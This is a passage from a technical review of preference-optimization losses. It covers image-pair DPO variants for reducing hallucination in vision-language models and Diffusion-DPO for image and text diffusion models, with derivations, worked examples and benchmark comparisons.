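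In the ablation on Bunny, adding only the image-pair loss to DPO raised the MMHalBench score from 2.28 to 2.50, and adding only the anchor raised it to 2.36. Adding both raised it to 2.96, a gain more than twice the sum of the separate gains. On Object HalBench, the image-pair loss alone cut faulty responses from 44.3% to 34.3%, the anchor alone cut them to 40.3%, and both together cut them to 27.0%. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that the image-pair loss matters most, but a good part of its effect depends on the anchor.

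mDPO has not always helped newer models. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, compared the methods on three VLMs. Their LLaVA-1.5 figures for mDPO on MMHalBench scores, AMBER and Object HalBench are identical to the published ones, so the new evidence comes from the other two models. On LLaVA-NeXT, the average hallucination rate over MMHalBench and AMBER was 42.1% after DPO and 34.6% after mDPO. Qwen2.5-VL hallucinated far less before training, at 24.3%, and its rate was 23.7% after DPO and 24.0% after mDPO.

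### The partition-function objection

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, argue that the image-pair loss is not the DPO loss it appears to be. Their argument has three premises:

1. DPO's loss can omit $\beta \log Z(m,q)$ from each answer's reward only if the term cancels.
2. The partition function $Z(m,q)$ generally changes when the image changes.
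3. The two sides of the image-pair loss have different images. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore leaves $c = \beta \log Z(m_w,q) - \beta \log Z(m_l,q)$.

mDPO's loss leaves $c$ out, so its margin is not the difference between two rewards.

An example with two possible answers and $\beta = 1$ shows the size of the gap. The full image shows two dogs, but the damaged one shows only sand, so neither answer is better than the other for the damaged image.

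| | Full image | Damaged image |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability of "two dogs" | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reference probability of "three dogs" | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Reward of "two dogs" | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of "three dogs" | 0 | 0 |
| Partition function $Z$ | 2.03 | 1 |
| Best model's probability of "two dogs" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Log-ratio of "two dogs" | 0.29 | 0 |

The reward for "two dogs" is higher by 1 with the full image, but the best model's log-ratios differ by only 0.29. The remaining 0.71 is $\log 2.03 - \log 1$.

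Suppose training forced the log-ratios to differ by the full 1. Even a probability of 1 for "two dogs" on the full image gives a log-ratio of only 0.51, so the model would also have to lower the log-ratio on the damaged image. If the probability of "two dogs" stays at 0.80 on the full image, the model must cut it from 0.50 to 0.25 on the damaged one, although the rewards for that image don't favour either answer.

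Liu and colleagues also show that leaving out $c$ changes the weight of a pair in the gradient but not the direction of the step, because $c$ doesn't depend on the model being trained. In the example, the weight at the start of training is 0.50 instead of 0.33. They expect a model trained this way to attend too much to uninformative images and too little to complex ones. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) repeats the objection and describes the leftover term as an offset that shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each training sample.

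The algebra is right, but the conclusion also assumes that reward levels are comparable across images. Comparisons between answers to the same image can't fix the absolute level of the reward, so one can subtract 0.71 from both rewards for the full image without changing the best model or any preference between answers. $Z$ is then 1 for both images, and the reward of "two dogs" differs between them by exactly 0.29. The "true" difference of 1 is therefore meaningful only under that assumption, which ordinary preference data can't test because annotators weren't asked to compare an answer to one image with the same answer to another. mDPO always labels the undamaged image the winner, so its loss keeps falling as the difference grows past 0.29 and even past 1. The objection shows that DPO's derivation doesn't justify the image-pair loss, but not that the loss trains models badly.

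### Giving each image its own answer

Liu and colleagues' repair, SymMPO, returns to comparing answers. It takes a second image $m'$ that resembles the first and finds the correct answer $y'$ to the same question about it. Each image's correct answer is then the rejected answer for the other image. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,q,y) - \hat r(m,q,y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r(m',q,y') - \hat r(m',q,y)\big).$$

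Both rewards in each bracket are for the same image, so the partition functions cancel. These are two ordinary DPO losses on a balanced pair, such as the photographs of two and three dogs, where the preferred answer for one image is the rejected answer for the other.

A symmetrical image-pair loss would use the same four implicit rewards but group them by answer instead of by image, comparing $y$ across the two images and then $y'$. The leftover terms would be $c$ and $-c$, which don't cancel because each is inside its own $\sigma$. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* extends the objection to this version.

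SymMPO adds a margin-consistency term, the squared difference between the two images' margins, on the grounds that near-identical inputs should produce equally strong preferences. This is questionable, because if the third dog is half hidden behind a windbreak, the preference for "three dogs" ought to be weaker than the preference for "two dogs" in the clearer picture. The term's weight is only 0.0001, and the full loss also includes ordinary DPO and an anchor.

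Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with three methods on the same 21,400 image-question pairs. For each image, a larger VLM wrote a detailed caption. A language model used the caption to sort the claims in LLaVA's own answers into correct and incorrect ones, then rewrote them as a preferred and a rejected answer. HallusionBench tests for visual illusions and for errors that come from a VLM's language model.

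| Training | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench, faulty responses (%) | AMBER questions, accuracy (%) | HallusionBench, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 56.5 | 71.8 | 41.7 |
| DPO | 2.44 | 12.9 | 71.3 | 40.2 |
| mDPO | 2.71 | 19.9 | 80.6 | 42.8 |
| SymMPO | 2.89 | 19.5 | 82.6 | 44.3 |

SymMPO beat mDPO throughout, but not by much. The gap on Object HalBench was about one response in 300. Plain DPO did best on that test, and again with the 13-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suspect that their captions miss fine detail and so add noise to the preference pairs. But plain DPO learned from pairs made the same way, so noisy captions alone can't explain why it did best.

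The ablation also doesn't show that the repaired comparison is the source of the gains. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$, accuracy on AMBER's questions was 81.7%, which preserved nearly all of the improvement over DPO, and faulty responses on Object HalBench fell slightly to 18.1%. The MMHalBench score dropped to 2.53, but it dropped further when the margin-consistency term (2.40) or the anchor (2.39) was removed instead.

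### Treating the loss as a plain contrast

The other reply to the objection is to stop claiming that the image-pair loss comes from DPO. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, argue that "preference" is the wrong idea for images, since a rejected image just doesn't match the given text and would be right for another. On this view, any loss that teaches a model to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones is legitimate, whether or not it is derived from a reward model.

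S-VCO uses the model's behaviour without an image as a midpoint. One term raises the answer's log-ratio with the matching image above its value with no image, and another lowers the log-ratio with the contradictory image below that value. S-VCO then swaps the images' roles, using the answer that matches the second image. The partition functions do not cancel in any of these comparisons.

Wu and colleagues tested S-VCO on MVC, their own dataset of about 11,000 image pairs. The figures below are average improvements over the untrained model across benchmarks for hallucination, vision, reading text and general ability.

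| Training | Data | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | VLFeedback | +0.8% | −0.1% |
| mDPO | VLFeedback | +2.3% | +1.9% |
| DPO | MVC | +7.5% | +4.7% |
| mDPO | MVC | +1.4% | +4.7% |
| S-VCO | MVC | +12.2% | +8.6% |

S-VCO beats plain DPO on the same data with both models, which suggests that a leftover partition function does no serious harm. Plain DPO also gained more from the switch to MVC than mDPO gained from its extra terms on VLFeedback, which fits the earlier evidence that informative pairs matter more than the form of the loss. Supervised training on both sides of each MVC pair lowered the second model's average by 2.0%, so the gain required some kind of contrast.

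Feng and colleagues moved further from DPO. PEA-DPO begins as a sum of ordinary DPO and the image-pair loss, but the version they trained has no reference model. With $\ell$ for an answer's average log-probability per token, given the question and an image, it is

$$\max\big(0,\, 1.5 - [\ell(m_w,y_w) - \ell(m_w,y_l)]\big) + 0.2\,\max\big(0,\, 4.5 - [\ell(m_w,y_w) - \ell(m_l,y_w)]\big).$$

Each term increases its difference until it reaches a target, then has no further effect. The terms use no implicit reward, so there is no partition function to cancel. The image target of 4.5 is extreme because it requires the answer's tokens to be 90 times as likely, on average, with the true image as with the damaged one. Few answers can meet it, since words such as "the" and "on" are likely with either image, so the image term probably stays active for most of training.

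PEA-DPO cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's faulty responses on Object HalBench from 53.6% to 4.3%, and on AMBER from 36.4% to 10.3%. Coverage fell from 51.0% to 46.7%, the lowest of the 7-billion-parameter models in the comparison. The 13-billion-parameter version also reached 4.3% on Object HalBench but lost only one point of coverage. Most of the smaller model's gain on MMHalBench came from comparing answers. Its score rose from 2.11 to 3.02 with both terms, to 2.81 with the answer term alone and to 2.44 with the image term alone.

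On present evidence, the partition-function objection matters little in practice. The best evidence for the objection is SymMPO's small lead over mDPO, but SymMPO also has a second correct answer and a consistency term that mDPO lacks. A clean test would be to train on the same four combinations of image and answer and change only how they are grouped.

### Choosing the second image

The choice of second image can determine whether the image-pair loss helps. When Wang and colleagues tried alternatives on Bunny, 27.0% of Object HalBench responses were faulty with small crops, 33.7% with larger crops (20 to 50% of the picture), and 40.7% with unrelated images. An unrelated image is too easy to reject because the model can tell a beach from a kitchen without checking details such as the number of dogs.

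Feng and colleagues instead erase a small but important part of the picture. They make 30 versions, each with a random mask covering 9% of the picture, and keep the one whose CLIP representation is least similar to the original's. Since every mask covers the same area, the least similar version should be the one that lost the most meaningful content. They compared this method with simpler ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column gives AMBER's measure of how many of the objects mentioned are not in the picture, and the last row comes from their ablation.

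| Second image | MMHalBench score | AMBER, hallucinated objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mask chosen with CLIP | 3.03 | 1.9 |
| Entirely black | 2.90 | 2.4 |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 2.1 |
| 30% of blocks masked | 2.64 | 2.8 |
| Rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 2.6 |
| No image-pair term | 2.81 | 2.5 |

Crops, masked blocks and rotation all gave lower MMHalBench scores than leaving out the image-pair term. MMHalBench has only 96 questions, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but the result for rotation makes sense. An answer that mentions two dogs is as true of the rotated picture as of the original, so the model can only learn to give it a lower probability by detecting the rotation.

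The loss trains the model to give the answer a lower probability with the second image. If that image is damaged, the model can do this by detecting black rectangles, noise or the odd proportions of an enlarged crop, without checking the answer against the content. Wu and colleagues therefore built MVC from pictures that differ in one detail, such as an object, a colour, a number or a position. They kept pairs that score as similar with SigLIP but as different with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. GPT-4o then wrote a question for each pair and reworded the two captions as answers.

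Most of these second images are still made with editing software, which can leave traces, so S-VCO also swaps the roles of the two images. A model that lowers every answer's log-ratio when it notices an edit reduces its training loss where the edited image should lose, but increases it by more where the edited image should win, as with the balanced pairs of dogs. When Wu and colleagues removed the swapped half of the loss, the average improvement on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave fell from 8.6% to 6.0%. Part of that fall may come from training on half as many image-answer combinations. The swap doesn't rule out every shortcut, since a model could learn that edited-looking pictures go with odd-sounding captions.

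Zou and colleagues added a better image as well as a worse one. Their method, OPPO, magnifies the region the model attends to, and trains the model to give the correct answer the highest probability with the magnified image, a lower one with the original and the lowest with a noisy copy. It cut LLaVA-NeXT's faulty responses on Object HalBench from 11.3% to 4.3%. When they shifted the magnified region at random, so that it often missed the relevant detail, the rate still fell to 7.5%, so more than half of the benefit evidently didn't depend on magnifying the right region.

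Real photographs contain no editing traces. SymMPO pairs each image with its nearest neighbour in the dataset by CLIP similarity. However, the neighbour may have the same correct answer, which leaves nothing to contrast. Zhang and colleagues, who mainly study microscope slides of tissue, use a second real slide with the opposite verified finding, because nobody can faithfully edit an image of several billion pixels.

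A harder problem is that most of a long answer stays true after a small change to the picture. If an edit removes one dog from a picture described as "two dogs are playing on a sandy beach", the image-pair loss lowers the probability of the whole sentence given the edited picture, including "sandy beach", which is still accurate. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *HII-DPO* that this makes models cautious and brief, and reduces their general knowledge.

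Tests of reading text in photographs give this some support. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, mDPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on TextVQA from 58.2% to 47.3%. Wu and colleagues, with a different setup, measured a fall from 46.4% to 41.7%, while plain DPO on the same data raised accuracy to 49.2%. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, however, lost no accuracy. Plain DPO can also cause most of the loss. On KIE-HVQA, another text-reading test, Zou and colleagues found that plain DPO cut accuracy from 43.5% to 29.0%, and mDPO cut it only slightly further, to 27.8%.

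For HII-DPO, Yang and colleagues look for pictures that reliably induce hallucinations. They use an object detector to find and mask an object, such as the sink in a kitchen, then ask the VLM for ten descriptions of the masked picture. If at least five mention the missing object, they keep the picture. The main loss is still ordinary DPO. It compares two answers to the same masked picture, so the partition function cancels. Both answers come from the VLM and share an opening, then differ in one sentence, which mentions an absent object in the rejected answer. The shared opening cancels from the margin, so the loss doesn't penalise the true statements in it.

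This cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's faulty responses on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.0%, compared with 9.3% when the researchers masked objects at random. Accuracy on TextVQA stayed at 58.2%. In a separate experiment, they used the masked pictures as rejected images in an image-pair loss, on top of an existing set of sentence-level preference pairs. Faulty responses fell from 5.5% to 1.5%, but scores on all four general benchmarks also fell, by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

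## Images as output: from exact likelihoods to denoising errors

Two images generated from the same prompt share a partition function, so the objection to image-pair losses does not apply. However, DPO also needs the likelihood of each finished image, which is not available. Diffusion-DPO, introduced in 2023 by a team led by Bram Wallace, is the standard method for replacing that likelihood with denoising errors. Its derivation takes four steps, each of which involves a compromise.

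### Why a path has a computable probability and an image does not

Each denoising step of a diffusion model is a random draw. The network computes the centre of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and the sampler draws the next, cleaner version from it. For a prompt $c$, the probability of one complete path from pure noise, $x_T$, to an image, $x_0$, is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c).$$

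This looks like the product for text, with one factor per denoising step instead of one per token. But unlike the tokens in a sentence, the noisy versions of the image that these factors refer to are not part of the finished output, so we have to integrate over all of them.

Adding up values on a grid could approximate that integral for one pixel and one intermediate version, but not for a full image. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used generator from 2022, works on a compressed encoding of 16,384 numbers. A grid with ten values for each number has $10^{16{,}384}$ points, and it covers only one of about 1,000 intermediate noisy versions. Generating paths at random and counting how many reach the image also fails, because almost none do.

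### From the path to the squared errors

Diffusion-DPO begins by moving the reward from the image to the path. As Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, set out, the implicit reward then compares the probability of the whole generation process under the two models. Since the dataset contains only finished images, the loss averages over the paths by which the trained model could have reached each one:

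$$\hat r(x_0,c) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0,c)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T} \mid c)}\right].$$

The partition function now sums over paths instead of images, but it still depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. The cost shows when one splits the probability of a path into the probability of the image and the probability of the route given the image. The expectation then equals

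$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0,c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{1:T} \mid x_0,c)\big).$$

The first term is the log-ratio that DPO uses for text. The second is never negative, and it grows as the trained model's routes to the image diverge from the reference model's. So if the trained model produces an image as often as the reference model does, but by different routes, the image's implicit reward still rises.

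Averaging over those routes would mean running the generator backwards from a given image, which nobody can do exactly. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished image. This takes little compute, because the mixing formula gives the noisy version at any timestep directly. But the model may never pass through these noisy versions when it generates. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, point out that the true routes of a diffusion model are typically curved, and that the added noise is unrelated to the noise the image was generated from.

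The substitution does have a precise meaning. Write $q$ for the process that adds noise. The average of $\log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)$ over paths from $q$ is the ELBO plus a term that is the same for every model. The margin becomes

$$\beta\big\{[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0^w) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w)] - [\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0^l) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l)]\big\},$$

which is the ordinary DPO margin with a lower bound in place of each log-likelihood. A difference between lower bounds is not a lower bound on the difference, so this margin can be too high or too low.

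Each ELBO is still a sum over $T$ timesteps. Computing it in full for every pair would be slow, so one would like to pick a single timestep at random and multiply by $T$. The obstacle is that the sum sits inside $-\log \sigma$ (where $\sigma$ without a subscript is still the logistic function). Because that function is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[m_t]\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma(m_t)\big],$$

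where $m_t$ is the margin estimated from timestep $t$ alone. Training minimises the right-hand side, which *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) accordingly describes as an upper bound on the original loss.

Suppose there are only two timesteps, with estimates of 3 and −1. Their average is 1, so the original loss is 0.31, but the average of the two separate losses is 0.68. If both estimates were 1, the two figures would agree. The bound is stricter than the loss it replaces. The model has to rank the pair correctly at each noise level, and a good result at one no longer fully makes up for a bad result at another. The bound also applies the viewer's single judgement of the finished images to every noisy version of them.

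The last step turns probabilities into squared errors. Given the clean image, the noise-adding process has its own Gaussian distribution for $x_{t-1}$, with a known centre $\mu^*$. For two Gaussians with the same spread $s$, the KL divergence is just the squared distance between their centres, divided by $2s^2$. The average log-ratio at one timestep is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\Big(\|\mu^* - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2 - \|\mu^* - \mu_\theta\|^2\Big).$$

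Each centre is a simple function of the true or predicted noise in the image, so these distances are multiples of the denoising errors. The algebra requires all three distributions to have the same spread, which Li and colleagues state as an assumption. It also leaves a factor that varies with the timestep. They note that in practice people set this factor to a constant, so the errors no longer add up to exactly the ELBO.

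### The loss and how training uses it

For an image with added noise $\epsilon$, let $d$ be the trained model's denoising error minus the reference model's:

$$d(x_0) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2.$$

The Diffusion-DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(-B\,\big[d(x_0^w) - d(x_0^l)\big]\Big), \qquad B = \beta\, T\, \lambda(t),$$

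where $\lambda(t)$ is the factor for the timestep. In words, the loss falls when the trained model gets better at removing noise from the preferred image, relative to the reference model, than at removing noise from the rejected one. The comparison with the reference model matters because some images are easier to denoise than others. A clear sky gives a smaller error than a crowd under almost any model, and subtracting the reference model's error removes most of that difference.

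One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt with its preferred and rejected images, and choose a timestep at random.
2. Add noise to both images at the level for that timestep.
3. Let the trained model and the reference model each predict the noise in both images, which gives four predictions.
4. Compute the four squared errors and combine them in the loss.
5. Update the trained model and leave the reference model as it is.

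The images come from the training set, so the model generates none during training. Each training step takes four passes through a network, whereas covering all 1,000 timesteps would take 4,000.

Published versions differ in whether the two images share a noise sample. Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) draw separate noise for each image in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, where they use the loss to fit a generator to individual users' limits on content such as violence. The training algorithm in *Diffusion-SDPO* by Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) draws one noise sample for both. In either version, the trained model and the reference model receive the same noisy version of each image. Otherwise, chance differences between noise samples could easily outweigh the effect of training, which is often tiny.

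Suppose the trained model's error is 0.0002 below the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.0001 above it on the rejected image. The bracket is then −0.0003. With $B = 2{,}500$, the margin is 0.75, the implied probability that a person would choose the preferred image is 0.68, and the loss is 0.39. For text with $\beta = 0.1$, the same margin corresponds to a gap of 7.5 between the two log-ratios.

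### Why the constant is in the thousands

With the usual text value of 0.1, those four errors would give a margin of 0.00003, and the loss would hardly change whatever the model learned.

| Combined constant $B$ | Margin in the example | Implied preference probability | Difference in errors needed for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 250 | 0.075 | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| 2,500 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.0004 |
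| 25,000 | 7.5 | 0.999 | 0.00004 |

Two conventions explain the size of $B$. Training uses one sampled timestep in place of all 1,000, so $B$ contains the factor $T = 1{,}000$. Common training code also makes the errors small by averaging the squared error over all the numbers in the encoding, while the formula sums it. Summed over 16,384 numbers, the difference of 0.0003 becomes 4.9, and a constant of 0.15 would give the same margin of 0.75.

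The constants used for images and language multiply different quantities, so comparing their sizes is not very informative, although 2,500 is, as Li and colleagues say, far beyond the range used for language. The margins can be compared, and a margin of 0.75 would be ordinary for text. Beta also keeps its role. A smaller value requires a larger change in the errors to reach the same loss, and so lets the model move further from the reference.

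Li and colleagues are on firmer ground about the gradient, which is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = B\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^w,t,c)\|^2 - \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x_t^l,t,c)\|^2\Big),$$

with $m$ for the margin. A training step is thus ordinary diffusion training on the preferred image and the reverse of it on the rejected one, with a shared weight. At the start, when $m = 0$, that weight is 1,250. Li and colleagues say that existing methods therefore need learning rates as small as $10^{-8}$, along with clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size. Their own method, which takes $B$ out of the front of the weight, trains at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a rate similar to the one for supervised training.

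This explanation is right for plain gradient descent, where multiplying the gradient by 2,500 multiplies the step by 2,500. It is less convincing for AdamW, the optimiser Li and colleagues use, because AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so a constant factor largely cancels. Reported learning rates can also mislead. In *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) describe scaling a base rate in proportion to the batch size as common practice, and their batch size is 2,048 pairs. A base rate of $10^{-8}$ for a single pair would then become about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which isn't small.

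The large constant also makes the weight $\sigma(-m)$ very sensitive to small changes in the errors, and no optimiser removes this effect. An extra 0.001 in the difference between errors moves the margin by 2.5, enough to raise a pair's preference probability from 50% to 92% and cut its weight from 0.5 to 0.08. The errors depend on the timestep and the noise, which both change every time the pair comes up. A pair can therefore have a large weight one time and almost none the next, for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

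### Flow matching: adding randomness to a fixed route

The derivation needs each denoising step to be a random draw, because only then does a step have a probability that two models can assign differently. A flow-matching model has no such draws. Once the starting noise is fixed, the predicted velocity determines the entire route:

$$dx_t = v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,dt.$$

If two such models predict slightly different velocities, each gives the other's next step a probability of zero, and the log-ratio is meaningless.

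In May 2026, Li and colleagues showed how to get round this by replacing the fixed route with a random one that leads to the same distribution of images. They number time as diffusion models do, with the clean image at $t=0$ and pure noise at $t=1$, so the velocity is the noise minus the image. Their random version is

$$dx_t = v_t\,dt - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\,s_t\,dt + g(t)\,dW_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy images at time $t$.

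The last term adds fresh random noise, and $g(t)$ sets how much. On its own, this noise would gradually spread the images out, so the middle term pushes each one towards regions where noisy images are more common. These two terms change the routes of individual images, but at every moment the noisy images have the same distribution as before.

The compensating term doesn't need a new network. For straight-line flow matching, also known as rectified flow, the direction in which noisy images become more common follows from the velocity:

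$$s_t = -\frac{x_t + (1-t)\,v_t}{t}.$$

A short step along the random route is again a Gaussian draw with a known spread. The centres for two models differ only by a multiple of the difference between their velocities, so the KL divergences turn into squared velocity errors. The loss has the same form as for diffusion, with $v$, the true velocity, in the place of the noise:

$$d(x_0) = \|v - v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2 - \|v - v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2.$$

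Only the factor in front changes, to $\frac{\beta T}{2g^2}\big(1 + \frac{g^2(1-t)}{2t}\big)^2$. It depends on $g$, which the model doesn't determine, since any positive value gives the same distribution of images. At $t = 0.5$, reducing $g$ from 1 to 0.1 makes the factor 45 times as large. As $g$ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, which is the original problem in another form. Li and colleagues avoid choosing $g$ by treating the whole factor as a constant, as in Diffusion-DPO. Their derivation therefore justifies the form of the loss but doesn't show how much weight each timestep should have.

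Practitioners had already applied preference methods to rectified flow, and Lu and colleagues remark that they typically just replaced the noise prediction with a velocity prediction. An early case was Stable Diffusion 3, a rectified-flow generator described in 2024. Its developers applied Diffusion-DPO to the versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained only LoRA matrices, which are small add-ons to the network's layers, for 4,000 steps on the smaller model and 2,000 on the larger. Human raters then compared images from the original and fine-tuned models for 128 prompts, with about three votes per comparison. The raters preferred the fine-tuned models for general quality and for following the prompt, and the developers noted better spelling in the images.

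The larger model also improved on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the requested objects. At 512 by 512 pixels, its overall score rose from 0.68 to 0.71. Its score for counting rose from 0.66 to 0.73 and for colours from 0.74 to 0.83, but its score for positioning objects correctly fell from 0.40 to 0.34. The raters compared each model only with its starting point, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rejected images and how much from further training on good ones.

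Li and colleagues made that comparison on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, using 210,008 pairs of images from recent generators and real photographs. They scored the results with HPSv3, a model trained to predict human preferences. On one set of 400 prompts, unmodified Diffusion-DPO raised the average score from 12.18 to 12.84, while supervised training lowered it to 11.99. The rejected images therefore seem to have helped, at least as measured by HPSv3.

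### Keeping the noise that made the image

Straight routes may make it possible to remove one of the approximations. Preference datasets usually store only the finished images, so training has to sample noise for them. Lu and colleagues instead generate their own pairs and store the starting noise with each image. Their method, PNAPO, computes the same four velocity errors at points on the straight line between each image and its own noise. If the model's routes are straight, these are the points it passed through when it made the image.

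Lu and colleagues generated two images for each of 20,000 prompts with the model they were about to train, and used a reward model, HPSv2.1, to pick the better one. They report that their method, PNAPO, achieves higher preference scores than Diffusion-DPO on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with much less computation. PNAPO also adjusts beta to the gap between the two images' scores and to the stage of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of noise.

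Taken literally, the reasoning also implies that PNAPO could not start training if the routes were perfectly straight. The reference model made these images, so at every point on the line its predicted velocity would be exactly the noise minus the image, and its error would be zero. The trained model starts as a copy, so its error would be zero too. The slope of a squared error is zero at its minimum, so the gradient would be zero for both images. Even if something else changed the model's weights, its error on the preferred image could only rise. PNAPO does train, so the routes in practice must depart from the straight line, and those departures supply its learning signal. Fresh noise matches the model's routes less closely but avoids this problem, because many combinations of image and noise produce similar blends and no model can predict the velocity perfectly.

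### The gap between the bound and the likelihood

Even with perfect knowledge of the ELBO, Diffusion-DPO would be optimising a stand-in. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, write the relationship as

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) = \log p_\theta(x_0) - D_\theta(x_0), \qquad D_\theta(x_0) \ge 0.$$

The gap $D$ measures how far the noisy versions made by adding noise to an image differ from those the model would have passed through when generating it. DPO subtracts the reference model's ELBO, which contains the same gap at the start of training, so the gap causes a problem only if training changes it.

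When training pushes the ELBO of a rejected output down, the likelihood can fall, or the gap can widen. Suppose that the ELBO of a rejected image falls by 10, while nothing changes for the preferred image and beta is 0.1 (with errors added up over the whole path). At least three different things could have happened:

| Change in log-likelihood of rejected image | Change in gap | Change in ELBO | Margin computed from ELBO | Margin computed from likelihood |
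|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | +10 | −10 | 1 | 0 |
| +2 | +12 | −10 | 1 | −0.2 |

The loss is the same in all three cases. In the second, the model generates the rejected image as often as before, and in the third, more often. In both, the model has become worse at removing noise from versions of the image that rarely occur during generation.

Jiang and colleagues argue that this happens gradually. Under idealised assumptions, a perfectly trained diffusion model has a gap of zero. The gap can't be negative, so zero is its minimum, and its gradient there is zero. The ELBO and the log-likelihood therefore have the same gradient, and the first training steps go in the right direction. As training continues, the gap opens and its gradient is no longer zero, so part of each step widens the gap instead of changing what the model produces.

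Jiang and colleagues checked this on a model small enough for exact calculation. It starts from two blanks and fills them in random order, each with A or B. It has only four possible outputs, so they could compute the likelihood, the ELBO and the gap between them throughout training. The gap grew substantially with FPO, a reinforcement learning method that substitutes the ELBO for the log-likelihood. It grew less, but still noticeably, with SPG, which uses an approximate upper bound for bad outputs. Adding a term that raises the ELBO of the model's own outputs limited the gap's growth.

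At full size, the same addition raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter text diffusion model trained with FPO from 12.5% to 75.4% on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that results varied considerably with the random seed, but a 63-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

These experiments used reinforcement learning on text and robot control, so they don't measure the gap in an image generator trained with DPO. The mechanism should carry over, since Diffusion-DPO also lowers the ELBO of rejected outputs without limit. The problem may even be worse there, because the remedy in *DiPOD* relies on fresh outputs from the model being trained, and offline DPO has none. Only training on preferred images tightens the bound, and those images may look quite unlike the model's current outputs.

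### Text diffusion models have the same problem

The Countdown model, LLaDA, starts with an answer made up entirely of masks and replaces them with tokens over a number of steps, in any order rather than from left to right. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that LLaDA was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens of text and 4.5 million examples of instructions with answers. LLaDA resembles an ordinary language model in size and purpose, but nobody can compute the exact probability that it writes a given answer. If it fills in one token at a time, it can produce a 100-token answer in about $10^{158}$ different orders, and the answer's probability depends on all of them.

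*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) applies DPO to this model by replacing each of the four log-likelihoods with an ELBO, as Diffusion-DPO does. It treats the ELBO's own bias as negligible and concentrates on sampling noise. Even if an estimate from a few randomly masked copies of an answer is right on average, the loss computed from it is too high on average, because $-\log \sigma$ is convex (Jensen's inequality again). Diffusion-DPO adopts the higher value as its objective, but *LLaDA 1.5* treats the excess as an error and proves that the variance of the estimated margin limits it. To reduce that variance, it draws more samples, spreads them over more timesteps, and gives the trained model and the reference model the same masks.

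The last of these measures corresponds to giving both image models the same noisy image. The first two would also work for images but would require more network passes per pair. A Diffusion-DPO step that averaged the errors over eight timesteps before applying $-\log\sigma$ would come closer to the original loss and give steadier weights, but it would take eight times as much computation.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GDSD*, disagree that the bias is negligible. They say the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood is large enough to degrade reinforcement learning and sometimes make training collapse. The two positions can be reconciled if *DiPOD* is right that the ELBO is a good approximation for a freshly pretrained model but a poor one after long training against bad outputs.

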